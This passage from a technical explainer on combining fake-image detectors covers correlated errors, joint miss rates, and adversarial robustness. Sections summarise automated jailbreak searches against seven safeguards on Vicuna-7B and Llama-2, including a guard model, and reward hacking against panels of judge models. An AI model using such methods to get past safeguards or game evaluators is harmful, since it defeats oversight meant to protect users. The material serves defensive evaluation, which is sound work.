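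Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they used invented distributions. In one of them, versions fail on 0.02% of inputs on average, and no input causes more than a tenth of the population of versions to fail. A majority vote then needs 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, while the independence formula predicts that five would be enough.

Under the model, the condition in Condorcet's theorem applies to each fake separately, so a larger panel can do worse even when the average miss rate is below one half. If 60% of possible detectors miss the fakes of some new generator, a single detector catches 40% of those fakes, a majority vote of three catches 35%, and a very large panel catches almost none. As the panel grows, its miss rate approaches the share of fakes that more than half of possible detectors miss. That limit can be higher than a single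 detector's miss rate, and in one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples the best number of versions was seven.

In this model, dependence cannot be negative on average, because a variance cannot be negative. But a particular pair can have negative dependence, as when two detectors miss entirely different fakes and so never miss the same one. The model assumes that detectors are sampled at random from one population, so it is too pessimistic when an operator deliberately chooses detectors with different weaknesses. It fits best when teams use similar methods and similar data.

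### Shared mistakes across 350 language models

Language models allow a much larger test of what makes separately built systems make similar errors, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of them answered the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models on two leaderboards picked the same wrong answer to the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used a regression to estimate how this rate depended on what the models had in common.

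| | HuggingFace leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | 13% | 33% |
| Added by a shared developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a shared base architecture | 7.6 points | Not available |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

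Two models' mistakes are more alike when the models share a developer or an architecture. They are also more alike when both models are more accurate, and on HELM this effect is far larger than that of a shared developer. An operator who chooses the most accurate models from different companies may therefore get less diversity than the company names suggest. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

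Part of the accuracy effect may come from the questions. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so a larger share of their errors may be on questions with one very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally attractive. The measure also doesn't count how often both models are wrong. A detector of fakes can give only one wrong answer for each image, so two detectors that are both wrong always agree. For detectors, the result is evidence that separately built systems acquire the same misconceptions, but it doesn't provide a joint miss rate.

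Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against job descriptions. They then simulated employers who each used one randomly assigned model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if 20 employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were probably unsuitable, so shared error does not explain the whole gap.

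Shared mistakes can also go unnoticed. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, and this generally overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the key contained the same mistake. An operator who labels test images with a detector, or with a model similar to one, will undercount joint misses for the same reason.

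### A low correlation with a high joint miss rate

The simplest model of a shared cause has two kinds of fake. A fraction c of fakes defeats every member, for example because compression has destroyed the evidence that all of them need. On the remaining fakes, each member misses independently at a rate m. Then

joint miss rate of n detectors = c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

Suppose c is 2% and m is 10%. Each detector misses 2% + 98% × 10%, or 11.8% of fakes. Two detectors both miss 2% + 98% × 1%, or 2.98%. By the identity for two detectors given earlier, the error correlation is

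φ = (0.0298 − 0.118²) / (0.118 × 0.882) = 0.15

In this example, 2% of fakes get past all five detectors, far more than the formula for the effective number of detectors suggests. The formula treats five detectors with a correlation of 0.15 as equivalent to 3.1 independent ones, but only 0.16% of fakes would get past three independent detectors with the same individual miss rate.

The table compares the common-cause model with independence and with a one-factor Gaussian copula, in which difficulty varies smoothly. In the copula model, each fake has a difficulty that follows a bell-shaped curve and affects all detectors equally. Each detector adds its own random variation and misses the fake if the total exceeds a cut-off. The settings used here give this model the same miss rate and correlation (0.15) as the common-cause model.

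| Detectors | All miss, common cause | All miss, smooth difficulty | All miss, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 2.98% | 2.98% | 1.39% |
| 3 | 2.10% | 1.1% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 2.00% | 0.26% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 2.00% | 0.03% | Practically 0 |

An operator who looks only at single detectors and pairs cannot tell the first two models apart. With five detectors, the models' joint miss rates differ by a factor of almost eight, and the gap widens as the operator adds more detectors.

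In the common-cause model, adding detectors with the same weakness eventually stops helping. With five detectors, almost every remaining joint miss comes from the common cause, so a sixth with the same weakness would barely help. A sixth detector unaffected by the common cause would cut the joint miss rate from 2% to 1%, even if it missed half of all fakes.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses the Gaussian copula to describe the errors of language models on true-or-false questions. It proves that even the best way of combining the answers has a minimum error rate, however many models are on the panel, because most of them fail on the hardest questions. If each model is right 90% of the time and the correlation between their underlying variables is 0.5, that minimum is 3.5%. But under the copula, at least one model will get any given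 question right if the panel is large enough, so the share of questions that every model gets wrong falls towards zero as the panel grows, whereas in the common-cause model it never falls below c.

### Sixty-seven models and seventeen shared failures

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured which of these two patterns 67 language models from 21 developers follow. It focuses on the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong.

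When every member gives a wrong answer, any rule that outputs one of their answers is wrong too, so its accuracy cannot exceed one minus the all-wrong rate. This limit applies to majority votes, weighted votes, and systems that choose one model to answer each question. For example, the nine judges in Kohli's panel were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 MNLI items, so no way of choosing among their answers could have been right on more than 94.9% of the items. For detectors, the limit applies within each class, so the share of fakes caught cannot exceed one minus the joint miss rate.

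All 67 models failed on the same 17 (5.2%) of the 330 mathematics problems they had all attempted. Choosing among their answers could therefore have scored at most 94.8%, which is 11.2 percentage points above the best single model's 83.6%.

On an easier mix of questions with 15 models, a perfect choice of model for each question would have gained 4.4 points over the best single model. The most successful of the four automatic selection methods Chen tried captured 9% of that gain, which was not distinguishable from zero. Majority votes among three models did worse on average than the best of the three.

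A low all-wrong rate can be misleading. Chen gave 130 multiple-choice science questions to 52 models and found none that every model got wrong. When 18 models had to write their own answers to questions from the same set, all 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions that Chen could fully grade. With only a few options, some model in a large pool will often guess correctly. Similarly, a detector that flags images at random would lower the joint miss rate, but only by adding false alarms.

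#### Why pairwise correlation cannot determine the all-wrong rate

Chen proves that in an ensemble with three or more members, individual error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all members are wrong at once. Chen notes that the mathematics is standard, and a small example is enough to prove the result. The table shows the share of fakes missed by a given number of detectors in two sets of three, with independent detectors for comparison.

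| Detectors that miss the fake | Set A | Set B | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Exactly two | 75% | 0% | 37.5% |
| All three | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |

Within each row, every detector is equally likely to be among those that miss. In all three sets, each detector misses half the fakes and any two both miss a quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet the detectors in set A never all miss the same fake, while those in set B all miss a quarter of the fakes. With only two detectors, their miss rates and correlation determine exactly how often both miss, by the identity for pairs. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how software versions fail together.

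#### The measured rate against the predicted rate

How much this matters in practice depends on how much more often real joint failures occur than pairwise failures suggest. Chen fitted a Gaussian copula to the 67 models, setting each pair's correlation to match how often both models were wrong. The copula predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the measured 5.2%. The simpler version with one shared difficulty predicted 2.1%. In random subsets of the models, the measured rate matched the simpler version's prediction for pairs but rose to about 2.5 times the prediction for the full set, as it would if the failures had a common cause.

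An earlier version of the analysis put the gap at a factor of 32 because Chen had calibrated the copula with the wrong correlation. The copula requires the tetrachoric correlation, which is the correlation between the continuous variables assumed to lie behind each right or wrong answer. It averaged 0.78. Chen had entered φ, the ordinary correlation between the right-or-wrong results, which averaged 0.53. φ is lower because reducing a continuous variable to right or wrong discards information. For two detectors that each miss 10% of fakes, for example, a tetrachoric correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a φ of only 0.25. Anyone who enters φ into a model of this kind will greatly underestimate joint failures, and may then mistake the gap between predicted and observed failures for a real effect.

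The corrected gap amounts to only nine or ten of the 330 problems, and the same number of faulty answer keys would be enough to produce it. The 95% confidence interval for the all-wrong rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, compared with the copula's 2.3%, or about 8 problems. The fitting procedure also had to lower the average correlation slightly to obtain a valid model, which probably widened the gap.

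Results on other tasks are similar but rest on even less data. On a harder set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed the same 13 of 298. On programming problems, all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63, about three times as many as the one-factor copula predicted. For the programming test, Chen kept only problems whose published solution passed the same grader, which removes one source of false joint failures. Together, the results make it likely that pairwise correlations understate joint failure in large pools, but by how much is uncertain. The results give little guidance for a system of three to five detectors.

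### When scores below the threshold add up

The ceiling applies only to rules that choose among the members' decisions. A language model that reads several wrong answers and writes a new one can exceed it. A rule that combines scores can too, because several scores below the threshold may together be strong evidence.

Suppose 1% of images are fake and three calibrated detectors each give an image a score of 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, none of them flags it, so every vote passes it as genuine. But a score of 0.45 is far above the base rate. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the odds after one score are 9 to 11, so each detector has multiplied the odds by 81. If the detectors are conditionally independent, the product rule gives

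fused odds = (1/99) × 81³ = 5,368 to 1

This is a probability of 99.98%. The linear and logarithmic pools both give 0.45 and miss the fake at the same threshold, so the benefit depends on adding evidence instead of averaging it.

It also depends on the base rate. If half the images were fake, a score of 0.45 would be slight evidence that an image is genuine, and three such scores would lower the probability that it is fake to 35%.

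The near-certainty disappears if the detectors share their evidence. Three copies of one detector would also give three scores of 0.45, but the correct probability would then be 45%. Kahn's weights give an intermediate probability of 88% for equally accurate detectors with a correlation of 0.5. The same three scores can therefore justify removing an image or leaving it alone, depending on the dependence between the detectors, which cannot be determined from these scores alone.

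Lowering the detectors' thresholds has a similar effect to adding their scores. At a threshold of 0.4, all three detectors would flag the image, and it would no longer count as a joint miss. The ceiling therefore depends on the thresholds as well as the detectors, and an operator can raise it by lowering the thresholds and accepting more false alarms.

Neither approach detects a fake that every detector scores like an ordinary genuine image. If compression has removed all the evidence that the detectors use, their scores will be near or below the base rate, and combining them will give no evidence that the image is fake. An operator who wants to know how much score fusion could recover needs the scores of the fakes that every detector missed, because a count of those fakes does not separate near misses from complete failures.

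## Attackers who target all the detectors together

A detector's miss rate on ordinary fakes is an average over images that nobody designed to fool it. An attacker can keep altering one fake until some version gets past every detector. Even if only 0.1% of ordinary fakes get past all the detectors, such a version may still exist.

The protection that extra detectors add therefore depends on how rare those versions are and how hard they are to find. Suppose an attacker makes random altered copies of a fake, and each copy has the same chance of getting through as an ordinary fake. Against one detector that misses 10% of fakes, 22 copies give a 90% chance that at least one gets through. Against three such detectors with independent misses, the attacker needs about 2,300 copies for the same chance. If the three detectors always miss the same images, the attacker again needs only 22.

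Real attackers rarely have to rely on random copies. If they have the detector itself, they can usually calculate how each small change to an image would affect the detector's score, and make the changes that help most. An informed attacker knows every detector and the rule that combines their scores. An attacker who knows only some of the detectors depends on transfer, where an alteration made to fool one detector also fools another. Results from testing against one kind of attacker are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform against the other.

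### Three detectors and one informed attacker

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They used a classifier that sorts small colour photographs into ten categories, and three detectors, designed by different teams, that try to recognise photographs altered to fool the classifier. The combined system flagged a photograph if any detector did. He and colleagues attacked this system with full knowledge of every part.

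He and colleagues measured distortion as the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. Fooling the classifier alone required a distortion of 0.11. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors required 0.18, about 60% more. In images of this size, 0.18 corresponds to a typical change of less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so the alteration was still invisible. They say the strongest detector alone required nearly as much distortion as the combination, but they give no figure.

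They also altered photographs to fool one detector at a time and checked whether the others caught them. The first detector examines pixels, the second the classifier's inner layers, and the third its final hidden layer.

| Altered to fool | Pixel detector fooled | Inner-layer detector fooled | Final-layer detector fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
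| Final-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Attacks can transfer between two detectors much more often in one direction than in the other. The final-layer detector catches 4% of the photographs made to fool the pixel detector, while the pixel detector catches 79% of those made to fool the final-layer detector. A single correlation for the pair would not show this difference.

He and colleagues suggest that transfer explains why the combination was weak. Transfer can only be part of the explanation, because 57% of the photographs made to fool the pixel detector failed to fool the inner-layer detector, yet attacking all three together needed little extra distortion. Low transfer protects a system from attackers who don't know about its other detectors, but much less from those who do.

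### Transfer between detectors of AI-generated images

Newer detectors follow a similar pattern. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors of AI-generated images. Three classify features from CLIP. The other four use convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters, and two of these, by Wang and by Corvi, have closely related designs.

Eddoubi and colleagues altered 5,000 images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. They made fakes look genuine and genuine images look fake, so a fully successful attack reverses the ranking and lowers the AUC to 0. When they attacked a single detector with full knowledge of it, its AUC fell to 0.05 or less. The table shows how far the AUCs of other detectors fell, as a percentage of their values on unaltered images.

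| Detectors the attack targeted | Fall for CLIP-based detectors | Fall for Wang's and Corvi's detectors |
|---|---|---|
| One CLIP-based detector | 78–95% | 4–6% |
| Wang's or Corvi's detector | 2–41% | 93–99% |
| All six except the one tested | 87–98% | 74–87% |

Attacks transferred mostly between detectors in the same family of architectures. Every attack on a single detector left at least one other almost unaffected, with a fall of 7.5% or less. This is a good reason to combine detectors from different families, since an attacker who studies only one detector will probably leave another working.

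The advantage largely disappears when the attacker targets several families together. When the attack targeted six detectors, the AUC of the seventh always fell by more than half, and the AUC of Wang's detector fell from 0.99 to 0.26. The six often included a close relative of the seventh, which helps explain the size of the fall.

In a further test, Eddoubi and colleagues altered images to fool all seven original detectors, then ran the images through five new detectors that other teams had trained independently. The new detectors' AUCs fell by 20% to 81%. One of the five was a version of AIDE, which QUORUM also uses, and its AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.60. The AUC of a simple classifier built on DINOv2 features, the kind that Nonescape uses, fell from 0.85 to 0.73. An attacker who had never seen QUORUM could therefore probably weaken two of its three detectors at once, though not disable them.

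These results are for each detector separately, so they do not show how well a fused score would have resisted the attack. The alterations changed the images measurably, and Eddoubi and colleagues do not call them imperceptible. Random noise within the same limits did far less damage, so the drops in performance came from the deliberate search. Eddoubi and colleagues saved the images without lossy compression, and a platform that recompresses uploads might remove some of the effect.

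### Intrusion detectors with a shared weakness

A combination can be more vulnerable to attacks than its best members if most of the others share a weakness. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) gives an example from network intrusion detection systems (NIDS). Alatawi trained fifteen classifiers to label records of network traffic as normal or malicious, then used eight attack methods to alter malicious records to fool one of them, a neural network, and measured how many of the altered records the other classifiers labeled normal.

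Alatawi combined the nine classifiers that did best on unaltered traffic. A majority vote let through 60% of the altered records, an average of the probabilities let through 55%, and a stacked model let through 52%. Two of the nine did much better alone. The paper's recall figures imply that LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, let through about 25%, and a second neural network about 32%.

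The vote failed because five of the nine members, a majority, each passed more than 60% of the altered records. One of the five was the network the attack had targeted, and the other four were based on decision trees. Alatawi had chosen members for their accuracy on ordinary traffic, which did not indicate that so many of them would fail together under attack.

The benefit of combining also varied with the attack method. The combinations let through as many as 98% and 95% of the records altered by the two methods that transferred best, but only 13% and 9% of those altered by two others.

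Alatawi gives two values for the average single classifier, 41% in the summary and 56% in the results. The recall figures support 56%, which would make the combinations about as vulnerable as an average member. The alterations targeted only one member, so the test did not involve an informed attacker. The test also changed numerical summaries of the traffic without checking that real traffic could produce the altered values.

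### Seven safeguards around a language model

Attacks that adapt to each detector make dependence harder to measure. The identity for joint misses requires two detectors to examine the same input, but an attacker normally prepares a different input for each. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three quantities in their study of layered safeguards.

| Quantity | What the attacker does | What it measures |
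|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Attacks each safeguard separately, with the same harmful requests | Whether the same requests get past both safeguards |
| Same input | Sends one prompt to both safeguards | Whether both miss that prompt |
| Assembled system | Attacks all the safeguards working together | What gets past the system |

None of these determines the others. For example, an attacker might get the same request past two safeguards separately, using a prompt for each that the other would have blocked.

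Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open language model from 2023 that refuses relatively few harmful requests. An automated search tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests, with three independent runs for each safeguard. With no safeguard, the search succeeded on 74% of attempts. Five safeguards made no measurable difference: two filters for unusual text, two probes of the model's internal state, and an instruction reminding the model to refuse. A sixth, which tries several randomly altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority outcome, reduced the success rate to 65%. The seventh, a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers (a guard model), reduced it to 3%.

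#### The same behaviour

For the 15 pairs of safeguards without the guard model, the correlation between the requests that got past each one ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Correlations this high can arise without any dependence between the safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the attack with no safeguard, the outcomes of different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so repeated attacks tend to succeed on the same ones.

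Five pairs exceeded 0.62, by at most 0.026. That excess is too small to count as a difference, because the three correlations between the control runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

The safeguards are still not independent, because varying difficulty raises the joint miss rate just as a shared flaw would. The control shows only that the correlation cannot be attributed to similarities between the safeguards on the basis of this experiment. The experiment also provides little evidence about safeguards that work. Attacking a safeguard that blocks almost nothing is effectively the same as repeating the control run, so most of these pairs were bound to have a correlation close to 0.62.

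#### The same input

Alotaibi and Ahmed next gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, which the searches had produced in one run. One filter and one probe blocked none of them, so their outcomes depended only on the model's own answers and had a correlation of exactly 1. That correlation came from the safeguards' inactivity rather than a subtle shared flaw. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison, so that an inactive safeguard is easy to recognise.

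#### The assembled system

Finally, they attacked the combined safeguards. The prediction in the table is the share of requests that got past every safeguard when they attacked each one separately.

| System | Predicted success | Actual success | Success against best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |

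With all seven safeguards combined, too few attacks succeeded for a useful comparison. The six weaker safeguards together did better than the best of them alone, but the improvement was less than half of that predicted from separate tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs, and none let through fewer attacks than its stronger member alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the safeguards, but chance could explain much of it. A search sometimes fails through bad luck, and the prediction counts a request as a success only if every separate search succeeded. If two runs with no safeguard each succeeded on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62 between them, both would succeed on only 67%. That 7-point gap involves no safeguards, and the gaps for the four assembled pairs were 7 to 9 points. Whatever the cause, the separate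 tests made the system look safer than it was.

The full system was also barely usable, because it refused 83% of a set of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, compared with 8% for the unprotected model.

#### A different attacker

In a second attack, another language model read each reply and rewrote the request, making about one-thirtieth as many attempts as the first attack. It succeeded less often against six of the safeguards, as expected with fewer attempts. But it succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model, compared with 3% for the first attack. An operator who had run only the first test would have concluded that the guard model was almost enough by itself. Both attacks led to the same conclusion about pairs, since no pair's correlation in the second attack measurably exceeded that attack's control correlation of 0.30.

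The results are less informative for Llama-2, a model of similar size that refuses more often. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, too few to compare pairs. The six weaker safeguards together let through 6.3% of attacks, against a predicted 1.3%. Both models are small and several years old, and a single set of 100 requests cannot show how current commercial systems would behave.

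### Searching against a fused score

An attacker who knows nothing about the individual detectors can still search for a fake that passes if the system reveals its fused score. Afrin and Shihab (2026) analyse this kind of search in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* for panels of judges, which are models that score the quality of written answers. A generator writes K answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest average score. An attacker does the same by making K versions of a fake and uploading the one that the fused detector scores as most genuine.

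Keeping the highest score favours answers that the judges overrate. Suppose each judge's error on an answer is a shared part plus an individual part u, with all the parts independent. As with correlated detectors, averaging over more judges reduces only the individual part. Disagreement, the variance of the judges' scores around their mean for one answer, also depends only on that part. For J judges,

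expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

If a search finds an answer that all the judges overrate equally, they will agree about it.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that an operator cannot detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every judge rates an answer two points too high, their scores are identical to those of accurate judges rating an answer that is two points better. The same holds for detectors that all underrate a fake. To find the error, the operator needs outside evidence, such as a verified label.

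They also derive a limit on how much a search can gain. If the errors have no heavier tails than a bell-shaped curve, and the average error has mean zero and variance v, the chosen answer's expected overrating is at most

√(2v × ln K)

Suppose each judge's error has variance 1, half of it shared. With one judge and 32 answers, the limit is 2.63. With four judges, v is 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 0.625, and the limit falls to 2.08. Even with unlimited judges, v falls only to 0.5 and the limit to 1.86. Generating about 1,000 answers instead of 32 raises that last limit back to 2.63, so in this example a larger search can cancel the whole benefit of adding judges.

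Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each problem from a very small language model. On average, the five judges together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did, and overrated their choices less. No way of weighting the judges measurably beat the plain average. About 37% of the test problems had a correct answer among the 32, but the average of the five judges picked one for only 10%, which left much room for improvement. This was a mild attack because the model did not use the judges' scores to improve its answers.

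### Defences against a coordinated attack

Trimming and similar repairs work only when a fooled detector's score stands out from the rest. An attacker who targets all the detectors can prevent this by making their scores agree.

He and colleagues tested a defence called feature squeezing, which runs one classifier on an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy against attackers who did not know about it. He and colleagues, who attacked with full knowledge of the defence, got past it with every image they tried. On the colour photographs, the outputs differed less, on average, for the altered images than for the originals.

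Reasoning-based fusion applies logical rules to the detectors' outputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2025 method by Kang and Li, and criticise such proposals for assuming that the detectors fail on different inputs without measuring whether they do. A rule can catch a contradiction, such as one detector flagging weapon instructions while another rates the text harmless, but an attacker who fools both detectors leaves no contradiction to catch. The attack on feature squeezing did not test logical rules, but it shows that an informed attacker can deliberately make a system's outputs consistent.

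#### Training members to differ

Another approach is to make the members less likely to fail on the same inputs. Abbasi and Gagné combined a general classifier of handwritten digits with specialists that each learn only some of the digits. They chose these subsets based on the mistakes that altered images usually cause, so that an attacker would struggle to make every member choose the same wrong digit.

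The attack by He and colleagues succeeded on every image they tried. They chose a wrong digit at random and altered the image so that the general classifier and every specialist covering that digit classified it as that digit. The average distortion was 2.50, compared with 1.38 for a single ordinary classifier. Training for diversity therefore increased the distortion needed by 81% but did not prevent the attack. Afrin and Shihab cite a similar finding by Eisenstein and colleagues for panels of judges. Panels were harder to exploit when their members already differed before the final stage of training, but errors common to all the members remained exploitable.

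#### Minimax aggregation

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, combine detectors that may each suit a different attack method. The operator doesn't know which method an attacker will use, so the rule prepares for the worst case. It chooses the fused score q that minimises

the largest value of D(s_k ‖ q) over all detectors k

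Here s_k is detector k's score, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra log-loss from using q when s_k is the correct probability.

With only two classes, the minimax rule's result depends only on the highest and lowest scores. Suppose one detector recognises an attack and gives 0.9, while three others give 0.05. The linear pool gives 0.26 and the minimax rule gives 0.46, so a single high score counts for much more under the minimax rule. Relying on the extremes is a weakness when an attacker has fooled a detector. For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.001, the minimax rule gives 0.41 and the linear pool gives 0.57, so only the linear pool catches the fake at a threshold of 0.5.

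Granese and colleagues report that their rule consistently beat single detectors on two standard image collections. In these tests, the attacker altered each image by several methods, and the system succeeded only if it detected every altered version. The test was demanding, but the attacker had no information about the detectors. Granese and colleagues analyse an informed attacker separately, so the main result is not evidence that the rule can resist one.

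#### Training on altered inputs

The largest improvement in Alatawi's experiments came from adding altered records to the training data. An ensemble of LightGBM classifiers trained this way classified only 3% of altered records as normal, with none from seven of the attack methods and 27% from the eighth. Its members were all of one type, and a single LightGBM classifier with the same training scored nearly as high on Alatawi's overall robustness index (0.95 compared with 0.98), so most of the gain came from the training data rather than from combining different detectors.

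The 3% applies only to the kinds of attack that the ensemble had trained on. The training and test records came from the same eight methods, aimed at the same neural network. Alatawi did not attack the retrained ensemble itself, which is what an informed attacker would do.

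## Measuring dependence and designing for it

To measure how often detectors fail together on ordinary fakes, an operator needs to run them on labelled images and count the shared failures. Researchers have proposed many statistics, usually called diversity measures, for summarising these counts. They are easy to calculate but are poor predictors of which set of detectors will work best.

### Diversity measures on one table of outcomes

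Suppose detectors A and B examine the same 1,000 fakes, and each misses 100 of them.

| | B catches the fake | B misses the fake |
|---|---|---|
| A catches the fake | 840 | 60 |
| A misses the fake | 60 | 40 |

These four counts are enough to calculate the usual measures for a pair.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | (60 + 60) / 1,000 | 12% |
| Double-fault rate | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
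| Q statistic | (840 × 40 − 60 × 60) / (840 × 40 + 60 × 60) | 0.81 |
| Error correlation φ | (840 × 40 − 60 × 60) / (900 × 100) | 0.33 |

Disagreement is the share of fakes that exactly one detector catches. The double-fault rate is the share that both get wrong, which for fakes is the pair's joint miss rate. Q dates from 1900. Like φ, it lies between −1 and 1 and is 0 when errors are independent, but it is always at least as far from 0 as φ is.

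Q can mislead when errors are rare. If B missed only 10 fakes, all of them among A's 100, Q would be 1 but φ would be only 0.30. If each detector missed 10 fakes, with none in common, Q would be −1, which suggests the strongest possible negative dependence. Yet two independent detectors with those miss rates would share no misses about 90% of the time.

Disagreement, Q and φ also don't measure how accurate the detectors are. If "catches" and "misses" were swapped in the table, each detector would miss 900 fakes, including 840 that both miss. These three measures would stay the same, but the double-fault rate would rise from 4% to 84%.

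### How well the measures predict the gain

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, examined how closely each of these four measures, and six others that describe a whole ensemble, tracked the improvement of a majority vote over the ensemble's best member. The table shows the absolute rank correlation across the measures in three of their experiments.

| Ensembles | Correlation with the gain |
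|---|---|
| Simulated, with every pair about equally dependent | 0.94–0.99 |
| All 563 possible patterns for three classifiers that each get 18 of 30 objects right | 0.51–0.74 |
| 14,700 sets of three classifiers trained on breast cancer data | 0.17–0.38 |

The measures worked well only in the simulation, where every member had about the same accuracy and every pair about the same dependence. In the second experiment, some pairs depended on each other much more than others. For one set of three classifiers, the majority vote was right on only 17 of 30 objects, one fewer than each classifier alone, even though the average φ was a promising −0.06 and the three were never all wrong on the same object. On each of the other 13 objects, only one classifier was right, and the other two outvoted it.

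On the cancer data, Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that the measures had no useful predictive value. Two of them showed the opposite of the expected relationship, since sets with a higher double-fault rate gained slightly more. This may be because weak classifiers share more errors and also leave more room to improve on the best of them.

A fourth experiment, with sets of nine classifiers on two other collections, compared the measures with the accuracy of the combination. The average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.30. The double-fault rate did much better in one case, where its correlation with the accuracy of the majority vote reached −0.95. Shipp and Kuncheva likewise found that, of ten measures, only the double-fault rate and a measure of how much difficulty varies between inputs tracked the accuracy of some combinations reasonably well. This did not surprise them, because both measures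 are indirectly related to accuracy. A low double-fault rate may simply mean that the members rarely make mistakes.

The gains on the cancer data were small, which made them hard to predict, and Kuncheva and Whitaker acknowledge that other ways of building ensembles might show a closer relationship. They still favour aiming for diverse classifiers, and recommend Q because it is easy to calculate and interpret. But an operator with labelled images has little reason to predict the combination's error rate from a diversity measure, because they can use the same images to measure the error rate directly.

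### How many fakes a joint miss rate takes

An operator can estimate the joint miss rate directly by dividing the number of fakes that every detector misses by the number tested. Unlike an estimate from pairs, this estimate requires no assumption about why the detectors fail together. But joint misses are rare, so the operator needs to test many fakes.

Suppose the operator tests n fakes and finds no joint miss. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

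upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Certifying a joint miss rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 fakes with no joint misses. A collection with 1,000 fakes, like the StyleGAN faces, is too small to certify a rate below 0.3%. Each joint miss raises the number of fakes needed.

| Joint misses found | Fakes needed to certify 0.1% |
|---|---|
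| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 5 | About 10,500 |

Even a system with a true joint miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of failing the smallest of these tests by jointly missing at least one of the 3,000 fakes. The operator should therefore plan for a larger sample and fix its size in advance, because adding fakes until the result is good enough would make the 95% figure too optimistic.

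The same count also limits the accuracy of any rule that picks one of the members' answers. In Chen's experiment with 15 language models, all of them failed on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9% to 5.4%. The best model was right on 92.3%, so such a rule could gain at most 5.8 percentage points, even if the true rate of shared failure is at the lower end of the interval. An operator can make this calculation before building a combiner. On a harder set, all 15 models failed on 6 of 200 questions, or 3.0%, with a wider interval from 1.1% to 6.4%.

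These bounds apply only to inputs like the ones in the test, drawn independently. If 5% of the 3,000 fakes are heavily compressed, finding no joint miss among those 150 shows only that the joint miss rate for heavily compressed fakes is at most about 2%. Thirty versions of each of 100 fakes may provide little more evidence than 100 fakes, because detectors tend to catch or miss versions of the same image together. The bounds also don't cover attackers who adapt. If an operator attacks each detector separately, the comparison also needs the correlation between attacks on an unprotected system as a control.

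### Choosing members by what they add

Suppose detector A misses 100 of 1,000 fakes, B misses 110 and C misses 200, all with the same false-alarm rate. Of the 100 fakes that A misses, B also misses 90, but C misses only 20. B therefore catches 10 of the fakes that A misses, while C catches 80, even though C is much less accurate overall. If the false alarms overlap equally in both pairs, A and C are a better choice than the two most accurate detectors, A and B, for a system that flags an image when either detector does.

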